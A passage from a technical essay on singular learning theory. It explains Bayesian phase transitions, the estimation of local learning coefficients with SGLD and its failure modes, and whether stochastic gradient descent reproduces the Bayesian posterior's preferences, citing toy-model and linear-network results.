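Region $B$ takes over when $n\,\Delta L$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda\log n$. With $\Delta L = 0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda = 5$, the switch comes near $n = 4{,}170$. (The equation has a second solution just above $n = 1$, where a large-sample formula means nothing.)

| Examples $n$ | $n\,\Delta L$ | $\Delta\lambda\log n$ | Approximate posterior odds |
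|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 23.0 | 3.7 billion to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about even |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the more accurate solution |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | over $10^{23}$ to 1 for the more accurate solution |

With few examples, the difference in loss matters little (it adds only 0.5 to the exponent at $n = 50$), so the learner favours the simpler solution, which has a larger volume of nearly optimal weights. As the sample grows, the effect of accuracy increases in proportion to $n$, while the effect of volume increases only with $\log n$. Doubling the sample squares the factor $e^{n\Delta L}$ but changes the volume ratio by a factor of only $2^5 = 32$. The simpler solution's lead still increases until $n = 500$, because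 up to that point each new example adds more to the complexity term than to the accuracy term.

The switch is fairly sharp. The odds go from 100 to 1 for the simpler solution at about 3,640 examples to 100 to 1 against it at about 4,690. The location of the switch is only approximate, because the calculation drops terms that can move it. If the prior put a hundred times more density around $A$, the switch would come at about 4,690 examples instead of 4,170. Chance variation in the sample could also easily move the switch by 700 examples in either direction if the difference in loss between the two solutions has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples.

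When the two solutions have equal loss, there is no switch, and the simpler solution's advantage grows as $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. This growth can be slow. If $\Delta\lambda$ is 0.5, the odds after 10,000 examples are 100 to 1. If the coefficients are equal too, the learner favours the solution with the higher multiplicity $m$. But when the multiplicities differ by one, this changes the odds by a factor of only about 14 after a million examples, and a difference in the constants could easily outweigh it. The equal-loss case matters for circuits because two mechanisms can make identical predictions. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and shows that two algorithms with the same outputs can have different local geometry. A Bayesian learner can then favour one of them even though both make the same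 predictions.

### Bayesian phase transitions

A Bayesian phase transition occurs when a different region comes to dominate the posterior as the number of examples or another setting, such as one in the prior, varies. For example, Watanabe reports that in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups, changing the prior on the groups' sizes can move the posterior between regions with different learning coefficients.

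Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the predicted transition as sample size changes. Their network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input that the network represents has a direction in the plane. In one solution, the directions for five inputs point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, the directions for all six inputs point to the corners of a hexagon.

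The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a learning coefficient of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half to the coefficient.

With these numbers, the two leading terms predict a switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which gives the hexagon less density because its weights are larger. This raised the prediction to 601. They then sampled settings from the posterior, using ten data sets at each sample size, and found that the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 examples. The formula therefore predicted the switch well in this network, but only with the constant included. Below about 400 examples the samples became hard to classify, and Chen and colleagues put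 little trust in the comparison there.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula explains how a learner could prefer a simple solution without an added penalty for complexity, and why it would abandon that solution once it had enough data. The explanation requires the learner to have a posterior and the sample to be large enough for the expansion to be accurate. The theorem does not specify how large the sample must be, and Chen and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment.

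Using the formula also requires knowing which regions are competing, because it compares candidates but does not find them. A region that nobody has considered may hold most of the posterior. Chen and colleagues could derive the losses of their polygons exactly, which is impossible for a language model, but even they do not claim to have found every solution.

A more technical weakness is that the noise condition may fail for region $A$. The condition holds automatically for a region that contains the truth, but $A$ cannot contain the truth because it has a higher loss than $B$. In a neural network, $A$ will usually be singular as well, and the condition can fail for a region that is singular and does not contain the truth. Watanabe notes that the free energy behaves differently when the condition fails, so Chen and colleagues have to assume it separately for each region.

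### The number of examples is not training time

The $n$ in the free energy formula is the number of examples, so it stays constant throughout an ordinary training run on a fixed data set. The formula therefore does not describe a network moving from a simple solution to a more complex one during training, although informal accounts often read it that way.

In the worked case, a Bayesian learner favours the simpler solution, $A$, with 2,000 examples and the more accurate one, $B$, with 10,000. Further computation on the same examples does not change its preference, so the learner with 10,000 examples never favours $A$ first. A network trained with SGD on either data set might still move from $A$ to $B$ partway through training, but the crossover in $n$ could not be the cause, because $n$ stays fixed.

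The two quantities are closer when training passes through the data only once, since every step then uses new examples, but they still differ. The posterior depends on which examples the learner has seen, regardless of their order, while the parameters that SGD reaches also depend on the order, the step size and the starting point. SGD also has to move from one region to the other, and the regions' posterior probabilities do not show how hard that is.

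Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate the length of that journey for an idealised learner that moves downhill while random noise of constant strength disturbs it. They consider two separate regions with equal loss and a barrier of height $h$ between them. At a low noise level $T$, the average time to get from $A$ to $B$ is approximately

$$C\,e^{h/T}\;T^{\,\lambda_A - d/2}\,\left(\log\tfrac{1}{T}\right)^{m_A-1},$$

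where $C$ is a constant. A lower learning coefficient lengthens the stay in $A$, so the geometry that increases a region's long-run weight also makes it harder to leave. But the barrier usually matters far more. At $T = 0.01$, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000, with almost no effect on the share of time that the learner eventually spends in each region. The result assumes noise of the same strength in every direction, which SGD does not have.

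Chen and colleagues state that a Bayesian transition and a transition during training have no necessary connection, and they never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon in a training run. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) identifies two gaps that a proof of a general link would have to close. The first is that Watanabe's theorem describes what happens as the sample grows, while a theory of training has to describe motion over time. The second is that the theorem's coefficients come from the population loss, while training uses the loss on one fixed sample, and the two losses may not have the same degenerate points.

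## Estimating the local learning coefficient in a trained network

The standard method for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a trained network comes from Lau and colleagues, who adapted an earlier method by Watanabe to networks with millions of weights. Their method perturbs the trained weights at random and measures how much the loss rises on average. If the loss hardly rises, many nearby weight settings work almost as well as the trained one, and the LLC is low.

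### The estimator

For trained weights $w^*$ and a training loss $L_n$ over $n$ examples, the estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right] - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

The average runs over weights drawn from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss. The second, with strength $\gamma$, keeps the samples near $w^*$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strictly the data constrain the samples. A value of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and smaller values let the samples spread to higher losses. The usual choice is $\beta = 1/\log n$.

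The formula follows from the volume law. Write $s$ for $n\beta$, and leave aside the pull, the sampling noise and any logarithmic factor. The integral of $e^{-sK(w)}$, where $K$ is the excess loss, is then proportional to $s^{-\lambda}$. The average excess loss of the samples is minus the derivative of the logarithm of this integral:

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = -\frac{d}{ds}\log\int e^{-sK(w)}\,dw \approx \frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

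Multiplying the average excess loss by $s$ gives $\lambda$. The average is $1/(2s)$ for $K = w^2$ and $1/(4s)$ for $K = w^4$, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4. Both match the exact values, and the calculation requires no change of coordinates.

With a million examples, $\log n$ is about 13.8, so $\beta$ is about 0.072 and $n\beta$ about 72,400. If the loss is 0.500 at the trained weights and averages 0.502 over the samples, multiplying the difference of 0.002 by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of about 145. A regular model with this coefficient would have about 290 parameters. Because $n\beta$ is large, an error of only 0.0001 in either loss changes the estimate by about 7.

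Chance variation in the training sample also adds error. An expansion from Lau and colleagues implies that this error is on the order of $\sqrt{\lambda/(2\log n)}$, or about 2 in the example. It is small relative to $\lambda$, but it shrinks very slowly as the data grow.

### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Nobody can calculate the average over $p(w)$ exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

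1. Start at the trained weights, $w_0 = w^*$.
2. Draw a batch of training examples and record the average loss on it.
3. Move the weights by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is fresh random noise, normally distributed with variance 1 in every weight.

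4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early part of the chain, and average the losses recorded in the rest.
5. Subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

The gradient term moves the weights towards higher $p(w)$, and the noise pushes them away again. If the steps are small enough, the two balance so that the chain visits settings approximately in proportion to $p(w)$. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step, and the batch loss takes no extra compute because the gradient calculation already produces it.

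Every sampler setting can be too high or too low. The table combines advice from Lau and colleagues with the discussion of $n\beta$ in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\epsilon$ | The chain has not spread out, and the estimate is too low | The chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or not a number |
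| Pull $\gamma$ | The chain can drift to a region with lower loss | The samples reflect the pull more than the loss |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The run takes longer than necessary |
| Batch size | Gradients and recorded losses are noisy | Each step costs more |
| $n\beta$ | The chain can cross into another region | The chain moves little, and estimates vary more between runs |

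Lau and colleagues found that step size matters most. They check it by calculating how often their steps would have been accepted by the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that rejects some of its steps to correct numerical errors. They aim for an acceptance rate of 90 to 95 per cent. In their guide, they recommend increasing the step size when acceptance is lower than this, but that appears to be a mistake, since larger steps cause larger errors.

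They also watch the recorded loss, which climbs from its starting value and should then level off. Even a slow upward slope can mean that the estimated coefficient is much too low. In their tests on linear and image networks, they discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain.

The effect of the pull is easiest to see in a bowl. If the loss has curvature $h_i$ along direction $i$, the estimator gives

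$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}.$$

Every curved direction adds one half to the true coefficient, however slight the curvature. It adds nearly that much to the estimate only if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$. With $n\beta$ at 72,400, a direction with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.49 if $\gamma$ is 1 but only 0.21 if $\gamma$ is 100. A stronger pull (larger $\gamma$) can therefore lower the estimate for the same network. Lau and colleagues recommend setting $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 for problematic chains, although they used 100 for a small language model.

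In practice, the step size and number of steps may limit how far the chain goes more than the pull does. For the largest networks in their tests, Lau and colleagues took 50,000 steps with $\epsilon = 2\times10^{-8}$ and $\gamma = 1$. Along a flat direction, noise of that size carries the chain a distance of about $\sqrt{50{,}000\,\epsilon} \approx 0.03$, while the pull alone would allow about 1. The step size and number of steps therefore set the region that the chain explores in such directions, and partly determine what the estimate measures.

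Using random batches also adds noise. If the losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a random batch of 500 has a standard deviation of 0.045, more than twenty times the 0.002 rise in loss that the estimate depends on. Averaging over 5,000 independent batches reduces the noise to 0.0006, but multiplying by 72,400 still gives an uncertainty of 46 in an estimate of 145. Instead of drawing independent batches, Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and work through it in fixed segments, so every example counts equally over a complete pass and much of this noise should cancel.

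### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks provide the main test of accuracy, because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues generated networks at six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, with random depths and widths. They reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices, which makes the solutions more degenerate. Each network generated its own training data, so its weights were a perfect solution.

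The 545 runs gave estimates close to the formula's values across the whole range of sizes. The estimates were also accurate when the chain started from weights found by SGD, as it does in practice. Some chains diverged, and only 54 runs cover the largest size. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports the same tests with the same settings, so the two papers count as one validation.

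One smaller test compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the whole data set at every step. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, their estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. In a second test, rescaling neighbouring layers of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude left the estimate unchanged, as the theory requires. But the experimenters had to set each layer's step size by hand here, because plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps.

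In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out a weakness in the linear-network test. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, but Lau and colleagues measured randomly chosen ones, whose LLCs can be higher. The formula therefore gave only a lower bound on the true LLCs of the solutions they measured.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark without this problem. They constructed solutions with the lowest possible LLC in networks of up to about 100 million weights. They also constructed arbitrary solutions and calculated the LLC of each. This calculation becomes infeasible for large networks, so those tests stop at about 10,000 weights.

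The comparison covered five samplers, the first of which was plain SGLD. Two others adapt the step size for each weight using the rules of the training methods RMSProp and Adam, taking smaller steps where recent gradients have been large. The last two use momentum, so each step partly continues the one before.

In networks of about 10 million weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD's average was accurate, a large share of its chains diverged. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights and less clear at 100,000.

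Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above $d/2$, the highest value theory allows for a model with $d$ weights. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, and plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. They also found that, in a four-layer transformer, the RMSProp version gave consistent estimates for a single attention head at different step sizes, while plain SGLD did not. The true value for that head is unknown, so this is evidence that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate.

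Researchers have since tried other samplers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses an adaptive version of SGLD similar to RMSProp. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, which automatically adjusts how far it travels between samples.

According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the largest language models studied with LLC estimates have about 100 million parameters. Ji and colleagues worked at the billion-parameter scale but used a simpler measure of curvature instead.

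### What the tests leave open

Deep linear networks are singular models with relatively mild degeneracy. Their LLC equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. For singular models in general, half that number is only an upper limit. For example, $K = w^4$ has one such direction, but its coefficient is 1/4, not 1/2. Success on linear networks therefore does not show that a sampler can measure this stronger flatness in a large network. Furman and Lau say that accuracy in deep nonlinear networks will remain untested until mathematicians derive exact LLC values for them.

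The theory behind the procedure is also incomplete. Watanabe proved that the estimator becomes unbiased as $n$ grows, but his theorem assumes exact sampling from a closed, bounded region in which no setting has a lower loss than $w^*$. The pull toward $w^*$ makes distant weights improbable but does not exclude them. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the method still recovers the LLC under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but have not found those conditions.

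The sampler also has no guarantee of convergence. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow no faster than in proportion to the distance from some point. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so networks with two or more layers fail this requirement. Mathematicians had already shown that samplers of this type can diverge under such conditions. Chains that stay near a solution still give good estimates in the benchmark, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the reason as an open problem.

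### Negative estimates and checkpoints that are not minima

The true LLC is always positive, but the estimate is negative whenever the average loss along the chain is below the loss at $w^*$. This can happen even when $w^*$ is a genuine minimum, if the chain leaves the region and reaches one with lower loss. Smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward $w^*$ make this less likely, but with the first two, the chain may end before it has explored the region, and a strong pull obscures the geometry. Lau and colleagues suggest a weak pull, smaller steps and a longer chain.

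The estimate is also often negative when $w^*$ is not a local minimum, which is normal partway through training. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, so there is no LLC to estimate at such a checkpoint. The procedure still produces a number, which researchers who follow networks through training must interpret.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, a loss that is a plain slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature. The samples settle downhill from the checkpoint, at a distance of $n\beta\|g\|/\gamma$, and the estimator gives

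$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta$ at 72,400 and a gradient of length 0.001, this is $-52$ if $\gamma$ is 100 and $-524$ if $\gamma$ is 10. A very slight slope can therefore outweigh everything else in the estimate, and the size of the effect depends on $\gamma$, which the experimenter chooses.

Cai then trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and sampled around checkpoints from 100 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives averages over the five networks. The first three estimates use the same chains and differ only in the loss subtracted from the chain's average.

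| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.79 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| Estimate, subtracting the checkpoint's own loss (the standard method) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Estimate, subtracting the lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Estimate, subtracting the lowest loss near the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Estimate from the variance of the loss | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

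The standard estimate stayed negative until about epoch 8. Between epochs 40 and 100, when the training loss was already low, it rose while the next two estimates fell. The direction of the trend depended on which loss Cai subtracted, so a rising curve in this experiment is weak evidence that the network itself became more complex.

The last row comes from a different formula, $(n\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[L_n(w)]$, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019. At a minimum of the loss, it also approaches $\lambda$, and it needs no reference loss because adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance. It needs a correction for batch noise, which Cai estimates by measuring the loss on several batches at each sampled setting. At epoch 40, this noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected figure.

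The variance formula does not solve the underlying problem. On a plain slope it gives $(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2/\gamma$, the same quantity as before but with a positive sign, so an obviously impossible answer becomes one that looks reasonable. Cai therefore treats the result as a description of how the loss fluctuates at a chosen scale, not as an LLC.

Furman and Lau avoid the slope by replacing the correct outputs at each checkpoint with the network's own current outputs. The checkpoint fits these outputs perfectly, so it is a minimum of the new loss. They tried this on deep linear networks that learn a map one dimension at a time, with long pauses in between. The estimate rose in steps as the network moved from one pause to the next and the training loss fell.

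Unlike the original estimate, the relabelled one measures how many nearby weights compute nearly the same function as the current network, regardless of how well that function performs. It can still be informative about a circuit that is forming, but it doesn't describe the loss landscape on which the network is training.

### Comparisons that hold up better than absolute values

Nobody knows the true coefficient of ResNet18, a standard image network, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates for networks that differ in one respect, such as training batch size, rather than rely on the absolute values. They tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments and kept those settings. They removed negative and divergent results by hand, and report that these were too rare to alter the curves.

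Such comparisons require the same loss function, the same $n\beta$ and the same $\gamma$, since these define the distribution the chain samples. When Lau and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on large weights, they left the penalty out of the sampling loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* likewise uses one fixed loss to compare models trained with different settings. The step size and number of steps should matter less, but they also need to match if the chain has not had time to explore the flat directions.

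Estimates of the local learning coefficient can rank two solutions correctly even when both estimates are inaccurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often samplers ordered pairs of linear networks correctly, and found that the adaptive samplers did so reliably even at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

The ranking of estimates is more reliable than the size of the differences between them, because a sampler's bias can depend on how degenerate the solution is. In the benchmark's smaller networks, plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions and was about right at the others. The adaptive samplers tended to overestimate it at the less degenerate solutions. Either bias exaggerates the gap between a simple solution and a complex one. Comparisons between networks of very different sizes are even less reliable, because each size needs its own step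 size.

Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters ten times from different starting points and obtained very similar estimates of the local learning coefficient. This agreement is reassuring but does not establish that the estimates are accurate, because a sampler with a consistent bias would produce it too.

A more demanding check is to vary the strength of the pull toward the trained weights and see whether the pattern persists. Cai repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four widths of the sampled region, the widest eight times the narrowest. The variance estimate fell and then rose again in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. But the pattern disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss variation that a constant slope could explain. Even a trend that persists across scales may therefore not come from the degeneracy that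 the LLC is meant to measure.

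## Whether gradient descent makes the Bayesian choice

The free energy formula compares regions of weight space by their share of a posterior, whereas SGD follows a single path to one solution. The two could agree in two ways, neither of which implies the other. Many SGD runs from different random starts might end in each region with a frequency close to its posterior probability, which would make SGD a rough sampler of the posterior. Or the stages of a single run might match the posterior's shifts between regions as the number of examples grows.

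### Training transitions in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues looked for matching stages in their network that squeezes six inputs through two numbers. Elhage and colleagues had introduced this kind of network in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with two rows and six columns and $b$ is a list of six biases. The active input takes a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

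Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. An active input also triggers the outputs of inputs whose arrows point in similar directions, and a negative bias suppresses some of this interference. Four arrows at right angles do not interfere, but they leave two inputs unrepresented. Five arrows in a pentagon or six in a hexagon represent more inputs, but they need negative biases ($-0.28$ and $-0.62$ respectively) to limit the interference.

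Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points of the population loss, or points where its gradient is zero. With six inputs, they identified 18 families of critical points, most of them variants of the square. In some, one or more corners are dead because the bias is so negative that the output never fires. In others, the network outputs a constant 1/12 for an input it does not represent. This is the input's average value, so it is a better guess than zero.

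Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. In one experiment, 30 runs started from a square with a little noise added, and fewer than a third of them moved from one known solution to another. In a second experiment, 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior for 100 examples. These runs spent long periods on plateaus whose losses matched those of the known critical points. The paper lists eight different transitions between plateaus, all of which lowered the loss and raised the estimated learning coefficient, a pattern it calls "opposing staircases".

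From these results they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves from solution $A$ to solution $B$, there is some number of examples at which the posterior switches from ranking $A$ higher to ranking $B$ higher. Neither solution has to dominate the posterior when this happens.

Free energy calculations supported the hypothesis for six of the eight transitions. The other two were inconclusive because the predicted swaps occurred at very small sample sizes, where the formula is unreliable. The estimated coefficients also barely changed in these two cases, from 1.9 to 2.1 and from 1.6 to 1.7, with standard deviations of nearly 1.

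However, no transition in the six-input network has been observed directly in both the posterior and training. The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon, but training never made that change. For the changes that training did make, the evidence about the posterior comes from the formula, usually with estimated coefficients. The closest match is the change from square to pentagon, which sampling showed in the posterior of a five-input network and which resembles a change that occurred during training with six inputs. The formula places this switch in the six-input posterior at about 380 examples, just below the range where Chen and colleagues considered their samples reliable.

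We can also use their figures to compare SGD with the posterior for the 1,000 examples it trained on. The table shows their longest chain of transitions, plus the hexagon. The last column uses the same approximation as their prediction for the hexagon, including the constant for the prior.

| Solution | Loss | Learning coefficient | Free energy above the hexagon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one dead corner, guessing two inputs | 0.153 | about 4.1 | 69 |
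| Square, guessing one input | 0.104 | about 5.8 | 33 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Pentagon, guessing the sixth input | 0.062 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 0 |

The first two moves lower the free energy, but the third raises it. The posterior for these 1,000 examples favours the plain pentagon over the pentagon with a guess by about 30 to 1, and the hexagon over the plain pentagon by about 1,700 to 1. The ranking of the two pentagon solutions swaps only near 1,600 examples. SGD made the third move anyway because it lowered the loss. This is consistent with the antecedent hypothesis, which requires only that a swap exist at some sample size. The hypothesis is therefore much weaker than the claim that SGD follows the posterior for its own data.

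The opposing staircases are also weaker evidence than they look. With the 18 families ordered from highest loss to lowest, the estimated coefficient rises at 15 of the 17 steps, so almost any process that moves between these solutions by lowering the loss would produce the pattern. Both experiments started from simple, high-loss solutions or from a posterior that favours them.

### Trained networks as samples from a posterior

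The idea that SGD samples from a posterior is older than its connection with singular learning theory. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei studied SGD with a constant step size. SGD first moves towards an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and with suitable settings these fluctuations approximate the posterior near that optimum. Samuel Smith and Quoc Le considered several minima in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). If the gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, which it is not, SGD would behave like Langevin sampling and visit each minimum in proportion to its posterior weight.

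Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared gradient descent with Bayesian sampling by experiment. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and a million random starts. They stopped each run when the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They counted each pattern of 100 labels as one function, so there were about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

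They estimated the posterior over the same functions with a Gaussian process, which is exactly equivalent to a Bayesian neural network with infinitely wide layers. The same few dozen functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

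Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional and recurrent networks, and on clothing images, film reviews and radar data. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of these networks' preference for simple functions that generalise well. The preference is already present in how random weights map to functions.

This is good evidence about outputs but weaker evidence about circuits. Two networks with different internal mechanisms count as the same function if they label the 100 images alike. The Gaussian process has no trained weights, so it provides no regions of weight space or learning coefficients to compare. The agreement may also be weaker evidence than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the error rates for individual images largely determine the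 probability of each function. Much of the match could therefore come from both methods tending to misclassify the same images.

### Diffusion near degenerate points

In *Almost Bayesian*, Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker develop a theory of SGD late in training that includes the learning coefficient. They treat the weights as a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the low-loss settings are the pores. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. In a porous material it can grow more slowly, as

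$$R(t) \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

where $d_s$, the spectral dimension, describes how fast the diffusing particle reaches new volume. The theory gives a limit of $d_s \le \lambda$ at late times.

If the diffusion rate $D$ is roughly constant within a region, then after a long time the probability of finding the weights at $w$ settles to

$$p(w) \propto e^{-L_n(w)/D},$$

with suitable units. A posterior with a flat prior is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, so the two distributions have the same form at different temperatures. In this theory $D$ depends on $\lambda$, so SGD can give regions different weights from the posterior because some are harder to reach.

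Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured how far the weights of several networks moved over time $t$ and found that power laws fitted the distances well. For a language model with a million parameters, the distance grew as $t^{0.33}$. For the image network ResNet18, the exponent was 0.004, so a millionfold increase in time would raise the distance by only about 6 per cent.

These fits do not show that the learning coefficient controls the motion. The researchers estimated $\lambda$ first and then chose $d_s$ to fit the measured distances, so any power law would fit with some value of $d_s$. Checking that $d_s \le \lambda$ is the same as checking that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion, where the exponent is one half. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the average learning coefficient correlated with total movement, which is more direct evidence.

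They also trained many copies of a small network on a toy data set, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and a posterior sampler reached each cluster. SGD reached one cluster more often than the sampler did, but after the temperature correction the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, the correction depends on a length scale, which they set to 0.5 by comparing the theory with the observed distribution of SGD solutions. For any scale below 1, their formula makes diffusion faster where $\lambda$ is larger, the opposite of what they describe.

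The theory assumes large batches, small steps and an approximate steady state, and it does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It describes the late behaviour of SGD within a region, so it does not explain why a run enters one region before another.

### Stages without a posterior

Training by gradient descent can proceed in stages even without a posterior or noise. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed this in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) by solving the training dynamics of deep linear networks exactly. The loss of these networks plateaus for long periods and then drops rapidly, although they only compute a matrix multiplication.

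A network with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose that it multiplies its input by $ab$, that the correct multiplier is $s$, and that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$. If the weights start equal and the steps are very small, the product $u = ab$ follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

While $u$ is tiny, it grows in proportion to its own size, so the loss hardly changes for a long time. Then $u$ rises quickly and levels off at $s$. If it starts at $u_0$, it reaches half of $s$ at time

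$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\log\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

The plateau occurs because training starts close to $a = b = 0$, a saddle point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions.

A wider linear network can learn several directions in the data. The singular value decomposition splits the correlation between inputs and correct outputs into independent directions, or modes, each with its own strength $s$. If the weights start small and suitably aligned, each mode follows the equation separately. With $u_0 = 0.0001$, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.3 and a mode of strength 1 at time 4.6. The network learns the stronger mode first, so the loss falls in two steps.

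Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that training from very small weights passes near a sequence of saddles, each corresponding to a linear map of higher rank than the last. They proved this for the passage between the first two. With larger initial weights, a wide network starts near a global minimum and far from any saddle, so this mechanism does not apply. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a theorem for the whole sequence in two-layer networks. If the weights start at scale $\rho$, training stays near each saddle for a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$ and then moves to the next in a time that does not grow as $\rho$ shrinks.

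The noise in SGD does not seem to change this picture much. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reduces the training of aligned linear networks to a separate random process for each mode. When the labels contain noise, the weights eventually follow an approximate Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with loss, as it does in a posterior. Without label noise, the long-run distribution along each mode is the same as for noiseless gradient descent.

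The saddle-to-saddle account therefore explains stages, and their order, from the training rule that engineers use. Its main weakness is its limited range. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports proofs for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data, but says that a proof covering all of training in deeper networks is still an open problem. The toy model of superposition is fairly close to the proven cases, though. Chen and colleagues note that without its ReLU, and with inputs of differing importance, it reduces to finding principal components, a problem in which a hierarchy of saddles is known to govern training.

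Rising learning coefficients are not evidence against this account. Aoyagi's formula gives a deep linear network a lower coefficient when the target is the zero map than when it is an invertible map. If a training run starts near zero and builds up an invertible map, the loss will therefore fall while the coefficient rises, whether or not a posterior is involved.

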